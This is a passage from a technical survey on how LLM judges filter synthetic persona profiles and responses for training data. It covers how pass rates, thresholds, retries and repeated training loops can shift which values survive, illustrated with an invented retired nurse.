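Human annotators removed much less when they checked similar material. They reviewed 945 items for the project's test set, each with a system message, a reference answer and scoring criteria, and about 2.5% failed. This suggests that a score below 4 doesn't reliably indicate that a person would find a message unusable. However, the annotators had a different task, so the gap doesn't prove that the small judge was too harsh.

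It is also hard to tell from the scores why a message did badly. The example preferences that the team wrote for GPT-4 Turbo include tones such as "self-pitying", "touchy" and "unstable" as well as "kind" and "polite". A message requesting a self-pitying tone could be coherent and still seem unnatural, and a combined score doesn't separate coherence from naturalness. A developer would need separate scores for each preference to find out whether a cutoff would favour the more agreeable ones.

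### Repairing profiles to fit a setting

In *Not All Personas Are Worth It*, Han and Heo (2025) edited profiles that failed a check instead of rejecting them. They used GPT-4o mini to decide whether each of 200,000 PersonaHub profiles suited a South Korean context. The model accepted 85,878 and rewrote the other 114,122 (57%). The resulting dataset, KoPersona, still has 200,000 profiles.

Their check tests whether a profile is useful for training a Korean assistant, which is narrower than testing whether the person could exist. A Polish student in Tarnowskie Góry is plausible but of limited use for this purpose, so the model changed the profile to a South Korean student in Seoul and kept the other details.

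Other edits changed what the person thinks. A Japanese political blogger fond of former prime minister Taro Aso became a South Korean blogger who criticises Japan's past actions but is exploring reconciliation. A health-conscious millennial who distrusts bottled water companies became one who prefers water filtered at home, with no mention of distrusting the companies.

Han and Heo intended KoPersona to reflect Korean cultural values, so a developer with the same aim might welcome some of these changes. But the edits can replace a person's view with one that seems typical of the country. A South Korean blogger who admires Aso would be unusual but could exist. The model also turned a retired coal miner into a retired factory worker, although South Korea had a coal industry and has retired miners.

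The evaluation rewarded this kind of edit. ChatGPT rated samples for how well they fitted Korean culture, and the average rose from 3.05 out of 5 for the original profiles to 4.55 for KoPersona. A profile with a stereotypically Korean opinion would score well on that measure. Testing whether the repairs preserved people's values would require comparing each profile before and after editing.

### Unusual and ambivalent people

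None of these projects reports whether its check flagged ambivalent people more often than people with settled views. Some indirect evidence suggests that a check based on what seems realistic could reject real people.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots behave socially, used a naturalness filter on rewritten user messages rather than profiles. A judge ranked each rewrite alongside three other messages by how likely a person was to have written it, and the filter rejected the rewrite if it came last. Seven annotators then tried to pick the real message from pairs containing one rewrite and one real message. They were right 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed the filter and 36% when it had failed. Guessing would give 50%, so the rewrites looked more authentic to them than the real messages did. If the same is true of profiles, a strict plausibility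 check could rate invented people as more plausible than real ones.

Survey data gives a better idea of how much ambivalence is normal. *Synthia* compared its profiles with real respondents to two Pew Research Center surveys, one on biomedical and food issues and the other on AI and human enhancement. It used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far answers to a group of questions rise and fall together across respondents. A value near 0 means the answers are almost unrelated, and 1 means they move together perfectly. Real respondents' answers had an alpha of 0.78 on the first survey and 0.83 on the second.

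Those scores don't necessarily mean that people's attitudes are very coherent, because alpha rises with the number of questions even if the links between them are weak. With k questions and an average correlation of r between them, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For ten questions, an alpha of 0.78 needs an average correlation of only 0.26. If the answers follow a normal distribution, about 42% of people would then be above average on one question and below average on another. A judge that flags related opinions for pointing in different directions could flag two in five real respondents on any such pair of questions.

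Invented people were less coherent than real ones on this measure. When models answered the two surveys as the *Synthia* profiles, alpha averaged 0.39 on both, compared with 0.34 and 0.35 for Anthology's invented profiles. Developers therefore have good reason to want more coherence across a set of profiles.

Rejecting contradictory profiles may not be enough to make a model's opinions consistent. In a first round of tests, the human-written PersonaChat profiles scored only 0.29 and 0.38, despite having the fewest contradictions per profile. A 30-word description gives a model little basis for consistent opinions on biomedical research, so the model has to guess. *Synthia* argues that internal consistency is critical for reproducing a population's opinions, but its evidence comes mainly from comparing sets of profiles that also differ in other ways.

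Alpha describes a group, so it can't identify any one person as incoherent. A developer could use it, or the correlations behind it, to compare a set of profiles with survey respondents. If family duty and free choice are only weakly opposed among real people, a realistic set should contain many profiles that value both. A profile-by-profile check that removed them would make the two values look more opposed in the remaining set than they are in the population.

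## How pipelines check that a response fits its profile

A profile can pass every check for internal consistency and still be paired with a response that doesn't fit it, so some pipelines have a judge read the two together. Developers ask the judge different questions, and what a pass means depends largely on the question.

### Five forms of the check

The table applies five forms of the check to the three responses to the retired nurse, who asked whether to move her mother into a care home. The case is invented, and a real judge might decide differently.

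| Check | Fitting response | Generic response | Caricature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: is it free of contradictions with the profile? | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| Score: how well does it reflect the profile, with a cutoff of 8 out of 10? | Probably passes | Fails | May pass |
| Claim by claim: how many of six claims in the profile does it use? | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Comparison: does it differ from a response written without the profile? | Passes | Fails | Passes |
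| Picking: can a judge match it to the right profile out of several? | Depends on the other profiles | Only by luck | Passes |

Asking a judge whether a response contradicts its profile, yes or no, is a weak test of fit. The generic response passes because it contains nothing specific enough about the nurse to be wrong. The fitting response is the most likely to fail, since a judge might decide that a woman who puts family duty first would never consider a care home.

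A score lets the developer choose how strict to be, but its meaning depends on the grading instructions. A response that caricatures the person scores very well if a 10 means using the profile throughout, but should score worse if a 10 means changing the advice in a way that would help that person.

For a claim-by-claim comparison, the judge splits the profile into separate statements and looks for each one in the response. Excluding the mother, whom the request also mentions, the nurse's profile makes six claims: her age, her old job, her widowhood, her sons, her belief about duty and her liking for plain advice. The fitting response uses four of these, leaving out her age and widowhood. The caricature uses three: the job, the belief and, because it is blunt, the liking for plain advice. This ranks the two responses correctly, but adding "as a 67-year-old widow with two sons" to the caricature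 would give it all six claims without improving the advice. The method's bigger benefit is its record of which claims each response used. Over thousands of responses, a developer could count how often each kind of claim went unused and find out whether responses draw on people's jobs more than their values.

Comparing the response with one written without the profile shows whether the profile had any effect, but not whether the effect was good, so Cheng and colleagues' test for caricature also checks for exaggeration. Requiring the two responses to differ can also reject good ones. If a nurse wants to convert pounds to kilograms, the best answer is the same as it would be for anyone else.

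How hard it is to pick the right profile from several depends on the alternatives. Suppose a judge sees the fitting response with four profiles, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If the other three people are a student, a farmer and a chef, the judge can identify the nurse from the words "you'll know from the wards", and a correct pick shows only that the response mentions her work. If one of the others is the nurse who puts choice first, the judge needs some sign of the value itself to tell the two nurses apart. Deduplication can delete these matched pairs, so a developer might have to write them specially for the test.

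Every check in the table that rejects the generic response can still accept the caricature. To catch both, a judge needs to consider whether the profile affects the response and whether the response still addresses the request.

### Two early pipelines

Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, started from PersonaChat and used a generator model to write candidate conversations. A group of critic models, each acting as an expert, selected the best ones, which the researchers then used to improve the generator. The resulting dataset, Synthetic-Persona-Chat, has 20,000 conversations.

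The critics pick the best candidate in each batch, so one that fits its persona poorly can get through if they judge the others to be worse. In the main result, the rate at which synthetic conversations lost to PersonaChat's in a test for signs of AI authorship fell from 17.2% to 8.8% over three rounds. That test doesn't measure fit, because a conversation can seem human without matching the persona behind it.

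In *PSYDIAL*, Han, Koh and colleagues (2024) used a separate filter for each requirement. They had ChatGPT write Korean conversations between two speakers, one representing a chatbot and the other its user, each with an assigned extraverted or introverted personality. ChatGPT also picked a sentence from a PersonaChat profile that suited the chatbot's personality and provided a topic. ChatGPT then checked whether each conversation reflected the profile sentence, showed the assigned personalities and used informal Korean. The pipeline regenerated and rechecked conversations that failed the personality check, for up to three rounds.

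| Round | Checked | Failed on profile | Failed on personality | Failed on style | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 1,051 | 208 | 1 | 2,740 |
| Retry 1 | 208 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 138 |
| Retry 2 | 67 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 37 |
| Retry 3 | 30 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 13 |

Han and colleagues trace the 1,051 profile failures to the earlier step, where ChatGPT couldn't find a sentence that suited the assigned personality, rather than to ChatGPT ignoring the profile. It favoured sentences such as "I love to dance" for extraverts and "I love to read" for introverts. When the researchers prompted it to explain, it answered that the sentences it passed over tended to be about jobs, family and abilities, so by that standard most of the nurse's profile would go unused.

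The personality filter rejected 7% of the conversations that had a usable profile sentence. On the retries, the overall failure rate rose to 34%, then 45%, then 57%, because each round contained only conversations that had already failed. Some of those failures were judging errors by ChatGPT. When both speakers had the same personality, it tended to compare them and label the slightly more outgoing one an extravert and the other an introvert.

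Only 17 conversations still failed on personality after the last retry, so this error can't have removed many from the final set. But it may have changed how the others were written. Two introverts are most likely to pass such a judge if both are unmistakably introverted, which pushes retries towards caricature.

### SysGen: rewriting the response

Jeong and colleagues mostly rely on rewriting to make responses fit. Their pipeline, SysGen, labels each phrase of a generated system message as one of eight types: role, content, task, action, style, background, tool or format. The same model that wrote these phrases then marks them as good or bad.

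The prompt for this check contains definitions of the eight types and two versions of the system message, but neither the question nor the answer. A good mark therefore means only that a phrase labelled "style" describes a style, not that the style suits the question or that the answer follows it.

The rejection rates depended heavily on the model. Across the five source datasets, Llama 3.1 8B marked 37% to 39% of "content" labels as bad, Qwen2.5 14B marked 54% to 74%, and Phi-4 marked 10% to 15%. For "background", the type closest to a profile, the rates were about 21% for Llama, 6% to 10% for Qwen, and 4% to 6% for Phi-4. Because each model judged its own phrases, the differences could come from how the models wrote the phrases or how they judged them.

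The overall losses don't measure fit either. With Llama as the generator, a step that checks label format removed 204,046 of the 219,965 lost items. With Qwen, it removed only 194 of 30,966.

The paper describes no filter on the rewritten answers, but the team used GPT-4o to audit samples. In one audit, GPT-4o compared the new answers with the originals, which had been written without the system message. This is close to the comparison with a response written without the profile, except that GPT-4o was not shown the system message, so it could judge only which answer handled the question better. It preferred the new answer 44.5% to 80.3% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

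The other audit did test fit, by having GPT-4o judge whether 100 answers from each model were aligned with their system messages. It accepted 91% for Qwen, 83% for Llama and 81% for Phi-4. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the answers are highly aligned, but using the same judgement as a filter would have removed 9% to 19% of them. For Phi-4, 19% would be roughly 147,000 of 773,878 items, though a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

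Rewriting seemed to help. On the test set from Lee and colleagues' project, Llama scored 3.98 out of 5 after training on the original data, 4.09 with the generated system messages added, and 4.21 with new answers as well. Phi-4 improved similarly, from 4.26 to 4.38 to 4.54. The team didn't test whether removing the poorly fitting answers would have raised the scores further.

### ComPASS: writing mismatches on purpose

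*ComPASS* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) scores fit directly. It presents training data for a companion chatbot with 12 tools, which can do things such as recommend music, tell a joke or manage a medical appointment. Each invented user has a background, a personality, and lists of tools they like or dislike for particular topics. Fit in this data therefore depends largely on using a tool the person likes, which is probably easier to judge than whether advice respects a value.

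For each of 6,000 user messages, GPT-5.1 wrote two responses that matched the user's preferences and two that conflicted with them. The conflicting responses go into simulated chat histories with negative feedback from the user, so the chatbot can learn to infer preferences from past reactions.

A program first checks that each response calls a tool correctly. A judge then assesses whether the response has the intended match or mismatch and whether it is a reasonable reply in general. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10, and the pipeline rejects anything below 8. The generator gets up to three more attempts, each with the reason for the previous failure. The paper doesn't name the judge, print its prompt or report how many responses it rejected.

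Four responses to each of 6,000 messages should make 24,000, but the final set has 22,276, which is 7.2% fewer. If the checks caused the whole gap, at least 7.2% of responses failed at the first attempt. The first-attempt failure rate could be much higher, because responses that failed and then passed on a retry are included in the final set. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of failing, only 6.3% of responses would be missing after four attempts.

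This design would have some strengths in the nurse's case. A mismatching response might advise her to start from the life she wants for herself, which would be sensible advice for the nurse who puts choice first. The judge would therefore have to assess which value the response reflects separately from how well it is written. The generic response should fail whichever label it is given, since it neither follows her belief nor goes against it. The caricature could fail as unreasonable because it doesn't consider how ill her mother is.

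The paper leaves out details that affect how well the check does this. If the prompt includes the expected label, the judge may simply confirm it. A strong match could also make up for weak advice if a single score covers both match and general quality.

Training on the responses that passed the filter improved preference alignment only slightly. A separate judge scored the model from 1 to 5 before and after fine-tuning. Its average for preference alignment rose from 2.50 to 2.66, while its average for empathy rose from 2.69 to 4.13. GPT-5.1, which wrote the training responses, scored 3.39 for preference alignment. Huang and colleagues didn't train a model on unfiltered responses, so the filter may still have helped.

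### The same cutoff for a different question

*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), which trains models for cybersecurity, also rejects samples that score below 8 out of 10, but the score measures general quality. In part of its data, a model proposes people who might read a given security document, such as a JavaScript engineer or a student, and simulates a conversation between one of them and a security expert.

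The judge is Qwen-30B-A3B, the same model that generates the data. It gives an overall score and six sub-scores, which cover instruction adherence, task completion, factuality, format and style, relevance and focus, and logical consistency.

None of the six is specifically about the persona. Instruction adherence could cover it if the judge sees and considers the instruction to write for that person. Even then, the cutoff applies only to the overall score, so an accurate, well-organised conversation might pass when the expert talks to the student and the engineer in the same way. That may be acceptable in cybersecurity, where most facts are the same for everyone, but it would matter for advice about a care home.

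The filters listed in *Muse Glimmer 30B* don't check persona fit either, although its training data also starts from invented people. They remove failed tasks, duplicates, incoherent text and claims that the evidence doesn't support. But for its privacy data, in which the model writes to someone on a user's behalf, the developers discard examples that include unnecessary information or omit necessary information. A fit filter could similarly reject caricatures for using too much of the profile and generic responses for using too little.

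### Consistency with the profile and between turns

In a longer conversation, a speaker can stay true to a profile but contradict an earlier remark, or do the reverse. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured these two kinds of consistency separately in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Their models played the person in the profile instead of answering that person, so the results are evidence about role-play.

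For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge sees the profile and one line of the conversation, and decides whether the line contradicts the profile. With T lines, the score is the share that pass:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σ J(profile, line t)

Here J is 1 if the judge finds the two texts consistent and 0 if it doesn't. For line-to-line consistency, the judge sees the conversation up to that point without the profile, and lists any earlier lines by the same speaker that clearly conflict with the new one. A single conflict makes the new line fail:

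line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(earlier line, line t), for t from 2 to T

Suppose a model playing the nurse says in all ten of its lines that people should live for themselves. Its line-to-line score is 1, but its prompt-to-line score is 0. If it instead mentions a sister in one line and later claims to be an only child, only the line-to-line score falls, because the profile doesn't mention siblings.

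In open-ended conversations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99 for consistency between its lines (line-to-line) but only 0.62 for consistency with its profile (prompt-to-line). When Gemma 2 2B played students with set learning preferences, it scored 0.93 for line-to-line consistency and 0.51 for prompt-to-line. A filter that checked only for contradictions between turns would have passed most of these lines.

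The third measure, a quiz, is the closest of the documented methods to a claim-by-claim check. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the profile, and the model playing the person answers them during the conversation. However, the model can see its profile as it answers, so it could get every question right even if none of those facts had affected what it said.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the prompt-to-line judgement as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scores well. Unlike a filter, which only selects from the generator's output, a reward changes the generator itself, so there may be no rejected items to examine for missing values.

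After this training, Llama 3.1 8B's prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% when it played patients with mental health problems and 20.6% when it played students. The same measure served as both the reward and the main test, so the scores would probably have risen somewhat even if the model had partly learned to produce responses that the judge scores highly without being more consistent. The researchers report that a small human evaluation supported the improvement.

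They also warn that their method may penalise people for changing their minds. If the nurse gradually came to see a care home as a way of doing her duty, the judge might mark her later lines as inconsistent. A model trained on that reward would learn to play people who can't be persuaded.

### Contradicting nothing and ignoring everything

The prompt-to-line instructions also show how easily a check can confuse contradicting a profile with ignoring it. They tell the judge to fail a line that contradicts the profile or whose intention doesn't align with it, and to pass a line that does align. They don't cover a line that neither contradicts the profile nor aligns with it, such as a remark about the weather, so the judge has to decide whether it passes.

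The generic care-home response is an example of this. It mentions the mother's wishes and the cost, which matter even to someone who puts duty first. Nothing in the response contradicts the profile or depends on it.

The response would also pass if the judge checked it against the profile of the nurse who puts choice first. If both pairs enter the training set, it will contain identical advice for two people with opposite values, on a question where those values matter. Training on these pairs would teach the model to ignore this part of a profile, even though each pair passed the check.

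A developer could detect responses that ignore a value in the profile by running the check a second time with that value reversed. A response that passes both times hasn't used the value. Some responses shouldn't use it, such as an answer about converting pounds to kilograms, so the developer would also need to decide which requests the value should affect.

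## How a small difference in pass rates changes the mix of values

A filter that rejects one value more often than others makes that value less common in the surviving set. A developer can use the pass rates to calculate the size of the change.

### The survival formula

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 profiles, of which 1,000 put family duty first. A filter keeps 60% of those and 90% of the others. That leaves 600 duty-first profiles in a surviving set of 8,700, so their share falls from 10% to 6.9%. For any value:

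surviving share = original share × pass rate for that value / overall pass rate

The overall pass rate here is 87%, and 10% × 60% / 87% gives 6.9%. If more filters follow with the same pass rates, the share keeps falling:

| Filters applied | Duty-first profiles | Other profiles | Duty-first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| One | 600 | 8,100 | 6.9% |
| Two | 360 | 7,290 | 4.7% |
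| Three | 216 | 6,561 | 3.2% |

After three filters, 78% of the duty-first profiles would be gone. A developer who looked only at the total would miss this loss, because 68% of all profiles would remain, not far below the 73% that SysGen kept with Llama.

Each filter multiplies the ratio of duty-first profiles to others by 60/90. The effect therefore depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, not the difference between them. Pass rates of 80% and 90% would reduce a 10% group to 9.0%, while pass rates of 10% and 20% would reduce it to 5.3%. When that ratio is close to 1, a single filter changes the mix only slightly. The ELTEX filter kept 69% of one class of generated message and 73% of the other. If the first class started at 10% of the messages, one such filter would reduce its share to 9.5%, and four would reduce it to 8.1%.

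The table assumes that, within each group, passing one filter makes a profile no more or less likely to pass the next. In practice, filters often reject the same profiles. If the second filter would reject only profiles that the first had already removed, the share would stay at 6.9%. A developer can avoid this assumption by measuring each filter's pass rates on the profiles that reach it.

### What a stricter threshold does

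Suppose a judge scores responses out of 10, and the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 7.5 for most profiles and 7.0 for the 10% group.

| Cutoff | Pass rate, most profiles | Pass rate, 10% group | Gap in points | Surviving share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 19.1 | 7.4% |
| 8 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.0 | 5.4% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 4.4 | 3.6% |

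The judge's half-point preference is the same in every row, but it changes the mix more at higher cutoffs, because raising the cutoff reduces the lower-scoring group's pass rate by a larger proportion. Anyone who monitored the percentage-point gap between pass rates would wrongly conclude that the strictest cutoff treated the groups most equally.

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal pass rates either. Suppose both groups average 7.5, but the judge's scores for the smaller group vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.8. That group's share would rise slightly, to 10.6%, at a cutoff of 7 and fall to 4.8% at a cutoff of 9.

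Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, applied cutoffs like these to profiles. They had a model write personas from people's social media histories, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including faithfulness to the posts and coverage of the person's main traits. A persona needed more than 8 for overall quality and more than 7 on everything else, and about 30% failed. That overall rate barely limits how much the share of personas holding any one value could have changed. If 70% of personas pass, a group that made up 10% of the original set could make up anywhere from zero to 14.3% of the filtered one.

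### Two causes of the same gap

A value can pass less often because the generator writes worse responses for it, or because the judge makes more mistakes about it. Let q be the share of a group's responses that truly fit their profiles. Then:

pass rate = q × true acceptance + (1 − q) × false acceptance

True acceptance is the share of fitting responses that the judge accepts, and false acceptance is the share of poor ones that it accepts. These invented figures produce the pass rates of 90% and 60% from the first example:

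| | Most profiles | Duty-first, if the responses are worse | Duty-first, if the judge errs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that truly fit (q) | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| True acceptance | 96% | 96% | 62% |
| False acceptance | 36% | 36% | 42% |
| **Pass rate** | **90%** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Accepted responses that truly fit | 96% | 64% | 93% |
| Rejected responses that truly fit | 36% | 4% | 86% |

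We cannot use the pass rate alone to separate the two causes, because it is one number and the formula has three unknowns. Running the judge on more data would only measure the same 60% more precisely.

Reading the rejected responses can show whether the generator or the judge is at fault. By the table's figures, about 4 of every 100 rejected duty-first responses would be good if the generator were at fault, and about 86 if the judge were. Estimating all three unknowns also requires reading a sample of accepted responses. The readers have to be able to recognise good advice for someone who puts duty first, or they may repeat the judge's mistakes.

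Both causes will often operate together, particularly if the same model writes and filters the responses. A model trained on few examples of people reasoning from family duty may write weak advice for them and also fail to recognise strong advice.

### Regeneration keeps the count but not the content

If a pipeline retries each failed response, nearly every profile survives. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tries each prompt up to five times and drops it if all five fail. If each try independently had a 60% chance of passing, only 1% of duty-first profiles would drop out, and their share would end at 9.9%.

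The responses can still change, because the survival formula also applies within a value. Suppose half of the drafts for duty-first profiles treat duty as a settled obligation, and half soften it with reminders to sometimes put oneself first. The judge passes 30% of the firm drafts and 90% of the soft ones, so the overall pass rate is still 60%. Of the accepted responses, 25% are firm and 75% are soft.

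Simple rejection would produce the same split, but it would also leave fewer duty-first profiles, which might prompt someone to investigate. With regeneration, the number of profiles for each value looks almost normal. The shift could be larger if the generator is given the reason for each failure, as in ComPASS, because it can then adjust its writing to what the judge favors.

Retries are rarely independent, as PSYDIAL's rising failure rates showed. If some duty-first profiles almost never pass, most of them will fail all five tries and be removed.

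Differences in pass rates show up in the number of tries. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* reports the average number of tries and the number of dropped prompts for each model. A developer who kept the same records for each value would see that duty-first profiles averaged about 1.7 tries and the others about 1.1.

### Quotas, weights and separate thresholds

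A quota sets how many items of each value the filtered set must contain, and the pipeline generates candidates until it meets the quota. To end with 1,000 duty-first profiles and 9,000 others after one filter, a developer would need about 1,667 duty-first candidates and 10,000 others. With three filters, the developer would need about 4,630 and 12,346.

The best evidence for quotas comes from mathematics. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a well-known training set whose makers had sampled the same number of answers to every problem and kept the correct ones. The hardest problems were the largest category, but 51.1% of them had no surviving answer, and they received only 10.5% of all answers. Tong and colleagues instead sampled until each problem had 40 correct answers, with a cap on attempts. In a second version, the hardest problems got up to 192 correct answers.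 Both versions had about 590,000 examples, and models trained on them did better across six benchmarks than models trained on a set of the same size built the usual way.

This worked because there was a known correct answer to check against, which profile data lacks. Suppose only 5% of responses for some group fit their profiles. The judge that accepts 96% of fitting responses and 36% of poor ones would fill the group's quota, but only 12% of the accepted responses would fit.

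Quotas also need a label for whatever they protect. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) controls how spread out a pool of synthetic questions is without using such labels. As the pool nears its target size, the method favours questions far from the pool's centre if the pool is too dense, and questions near the centre if it is too sparse. However, a particular value could disappear from the pool without moving the density off target.

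Reweighting keeps the same surviving examples but makes some count more in training. The weight that restores the original mix is the overall pass rate divided by the value's own pass rate. For each duty-first profile, that is 0.87/0.60, or 1.45, after one filter and 3.1 after three. Reweighting takes less work than generating more data, but tripling the weight of 216 profiles adds no new people, and it also triples the influence of any flawed responses among them. It can't restore a value with a pass rate of zero, because no examples of it remain.

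Hu and colleagues used a related method to match their personas to real people. A model answered a personality questionnaire as each persona, and the team compared its answers with those of over a million people. For each persona, the team calculated a ratio: how common its answers were among people, divided by how common those answers were among the personas. They kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios, then sampled from this group, favoring personas whose answers were close to real ones. Inverse pass-rate weights use the same kind of ratio, but the target is the unfiltered pool instead of a human population. Because the team matched personality traits, their method wouldn't necessarily correct a shift in values.

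Setting a separate cutoff for each group can equalize their pass rates. In the example with average scores of 7.5 and 7.0, a cutoff of 8 for most profiles and 7.5 for the group that makes up 10% of profiles would pass 30.9% of each, keeping the smaller group's share at 10%.

### Whether the remedies admit weaker data

One objection to these remedies is that they put back some of the poor examples a filter is meant to remove. This applies most directly to separate thresholds. With the lower cutoff, the group's accepted responses would average 8.1, compared with 8.6 for everyone else.

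Whether those responses are weaker depends on why the group scores lower. If the judge marks this group down by half a point for no good reason, a cutoff of 7.5 holds it to the same standard as everyone else, and a single cutoff of 8 is unfair to it. If the responses really are half a point worse, the objection is correct, and the lower cutoff lets in weaker responses.

Even then, a small group adds few poor examples to the whole set. In the table's case where the generator writes worse responses for duty-first profiles, 6.2% of all accepted responses don't fit their profiles after one filter. A quota that brings the group back to 10% raises this to 7.2%. If the judge is at fault instead, the same quota raises the figure only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

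That reply works less well for users who hold the value. In the weak-generator case, more than a third of the accepted duty-first responses don't fit, so the extra examples would partly teach the model to give these users advice that ignores what they said. A better prompt or a different generator for that group would raise both q and the pass rate. Lowering the threshold makes more sense once readers have found good responses among the rejects.

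All three remedies also need a target mix of values, and the unfiltered pool may be a poor one because its mix largely reflects the generator's tendencies. A developer could instead base the target on a survey of likely users, or represent several values equally so that the model learns to follow each.

### When filtered data trains the next generator

If a developer trains a model on the surviving set and uses it to write the next pool, the same filters act on a mix they have already changed. If each new model reproduced its training mix exactly, ten rounds with pass rates of 60% and 90% would reduce the duty-first share from 10% to about 0.2%.

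Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop of this kind. In each round a model produces K candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, a number for how much the person likes it. The share of outputs of type x then changes as follows:

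next share of x = current share of x × H(x)

H(x) measures how often x wins compared with the average candidate, so it corresponds to a value's pass rate divided by the overall pass rate. Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated rounds concentrate all outputs on the types with the highest reward. They assumed that the reward never changes, the model can represent any distribution perfectly, and the initial model already produces some outputs with the highest reward.

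Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, the model ended up producing almost only planes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it had chosen, which doesn't explicitly favour any class. The class shares still became more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge that scores clarity could shift the mix of values in the same way if it more readily recognises advice based on some values as clear.

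Real data limits the drift. When two-thirds of each round's training data came from real images, the class shares in the second experiment stayed roughly equal. Similarly, in the survival formula, if half of the data in every round has the original 10% share, the duty-first share settles at about 7.6% instead of falling towards zero.

Proving that such a loop converges requires more real data than that. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) allowed for inconsistent choices and differences between people. They proved that the loop converges to a single outcome if fixed reference data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of each round's training data, where K is the number of candidates people choose among. With four candidates, that is 75%. Whether the loop converges with less remains open. They also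 found that without reference data, even small changes in the reward can alter the final mix. Their model averages people's differences into one score for each output, so it doesn't describe a lasting minority who want something else.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, gave such a minority its own reward. Each selection uses one of two rewards, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Both kinds of output survive indefinitely if the two preferences favour clearly different outputs and each reward's probability of being used is greater than its leakage. Leakage is a number between 0 and 1 that caps how much a reward boosts the other preference's favourites relative to its own. If the minority's reward is used with probability m and has a leakage of κ, the long-run share of the minority's favourites is at least (m − κ)/(1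 − κ). With m at 10% and κ at 5%, the guaranteed share is 5.3%. With m still at 10%, there is no guaranteed share if κ is 10% or more.

The image experiments were less encouraging for small minorities. When two preferences were equally common, the entropy of the classes, a measure of their variety, was 1.10. It fell to 0.79 when one preference applied 40% of the time, and to 0.04 when it applied 30% of the time, about the same as with a single preference.

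A profile-fit judge resembles the arrangement with several rewards, because it should score each response by the values in its own profile. A general quality judge that never sees the profile applies one reward to everyone. An earlier paper, *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), considers two such judges in sequence. A model's owner selects outputs first, and the public selects from what remains. Over many rounds, only outputs that both rate highest survive. If they have no favourites in common, the survivors are the outputs the public prefers among the owner's favourites. The result assumes fixed preferences and a growing dataset in which the original data becomes negligible. In a single round of pass-or-fail filters, the order makes no difference, since an item has to pass them all.

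These models describe people choosing the best of several candidates. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that accepts or rejects each item, which is closer to a judge with a threshold. It shows that filtering can improve the model at first, but repeated rounds pull it towards the verifier's assumptions, including its errors. The verifier's strictness affects how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. The proof covers only linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, though experiments with handwritten digits and a small language model showed a similar pattern. If the same holds for profiles, loosening the threshold would delay a biased judge's effect on the mix of values but not prevent it.

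The judge's preferences may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who gradually come to prefer what the model shows them. Any output with a large enough early lead in both the model and the users' tastes then comes to dominate, unless each round includes enough reference data. The paper models human users, but a developer who retrained the judge on the surviving set might create the same loop. Reference data also has limits. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a modest amount of real data failed to protect an image model when some of the selections were malicious.

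Nobody ran these experiments on profiles, and things other than a filter can shift a model over several rounds. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that language models repeatedly trained on synthetic biographies showed growing disparities between demographic groups, even while a standard measure of text prediction improved. It attributes this to repeated training on synthetic text, not to filtering. A developer who saw duty-first answers fade over several rounds would need a parallel training run without the filter to find out how much of the change the filter caused.

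## How often judges agree with people about profile fit

To find out whether a judge rejects good responses or accepts poor ones, a developer has to compare its decisions with another set. Researchers have used four kinds: the same judge's decisions on another run, a second model's decisions, those of outside annotators who read the profile, and those of the person the profile describes. The retired nurse is invented and can't provide the last kind, so that evidence has to come from real people.

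### Raw agreement and kappa

Many studies report raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Raw agreement can be high even when a judge misses most of the responses it should reject. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses don't fit their profiles, and a judge rejects 20 responses, only 10 of which are among the 50. The judge lets through 40 of the 50 poor responses but still agrees with a perfect human reader on 950 of the 1,000, or 95%, the same as a judge that accepted everything.

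Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

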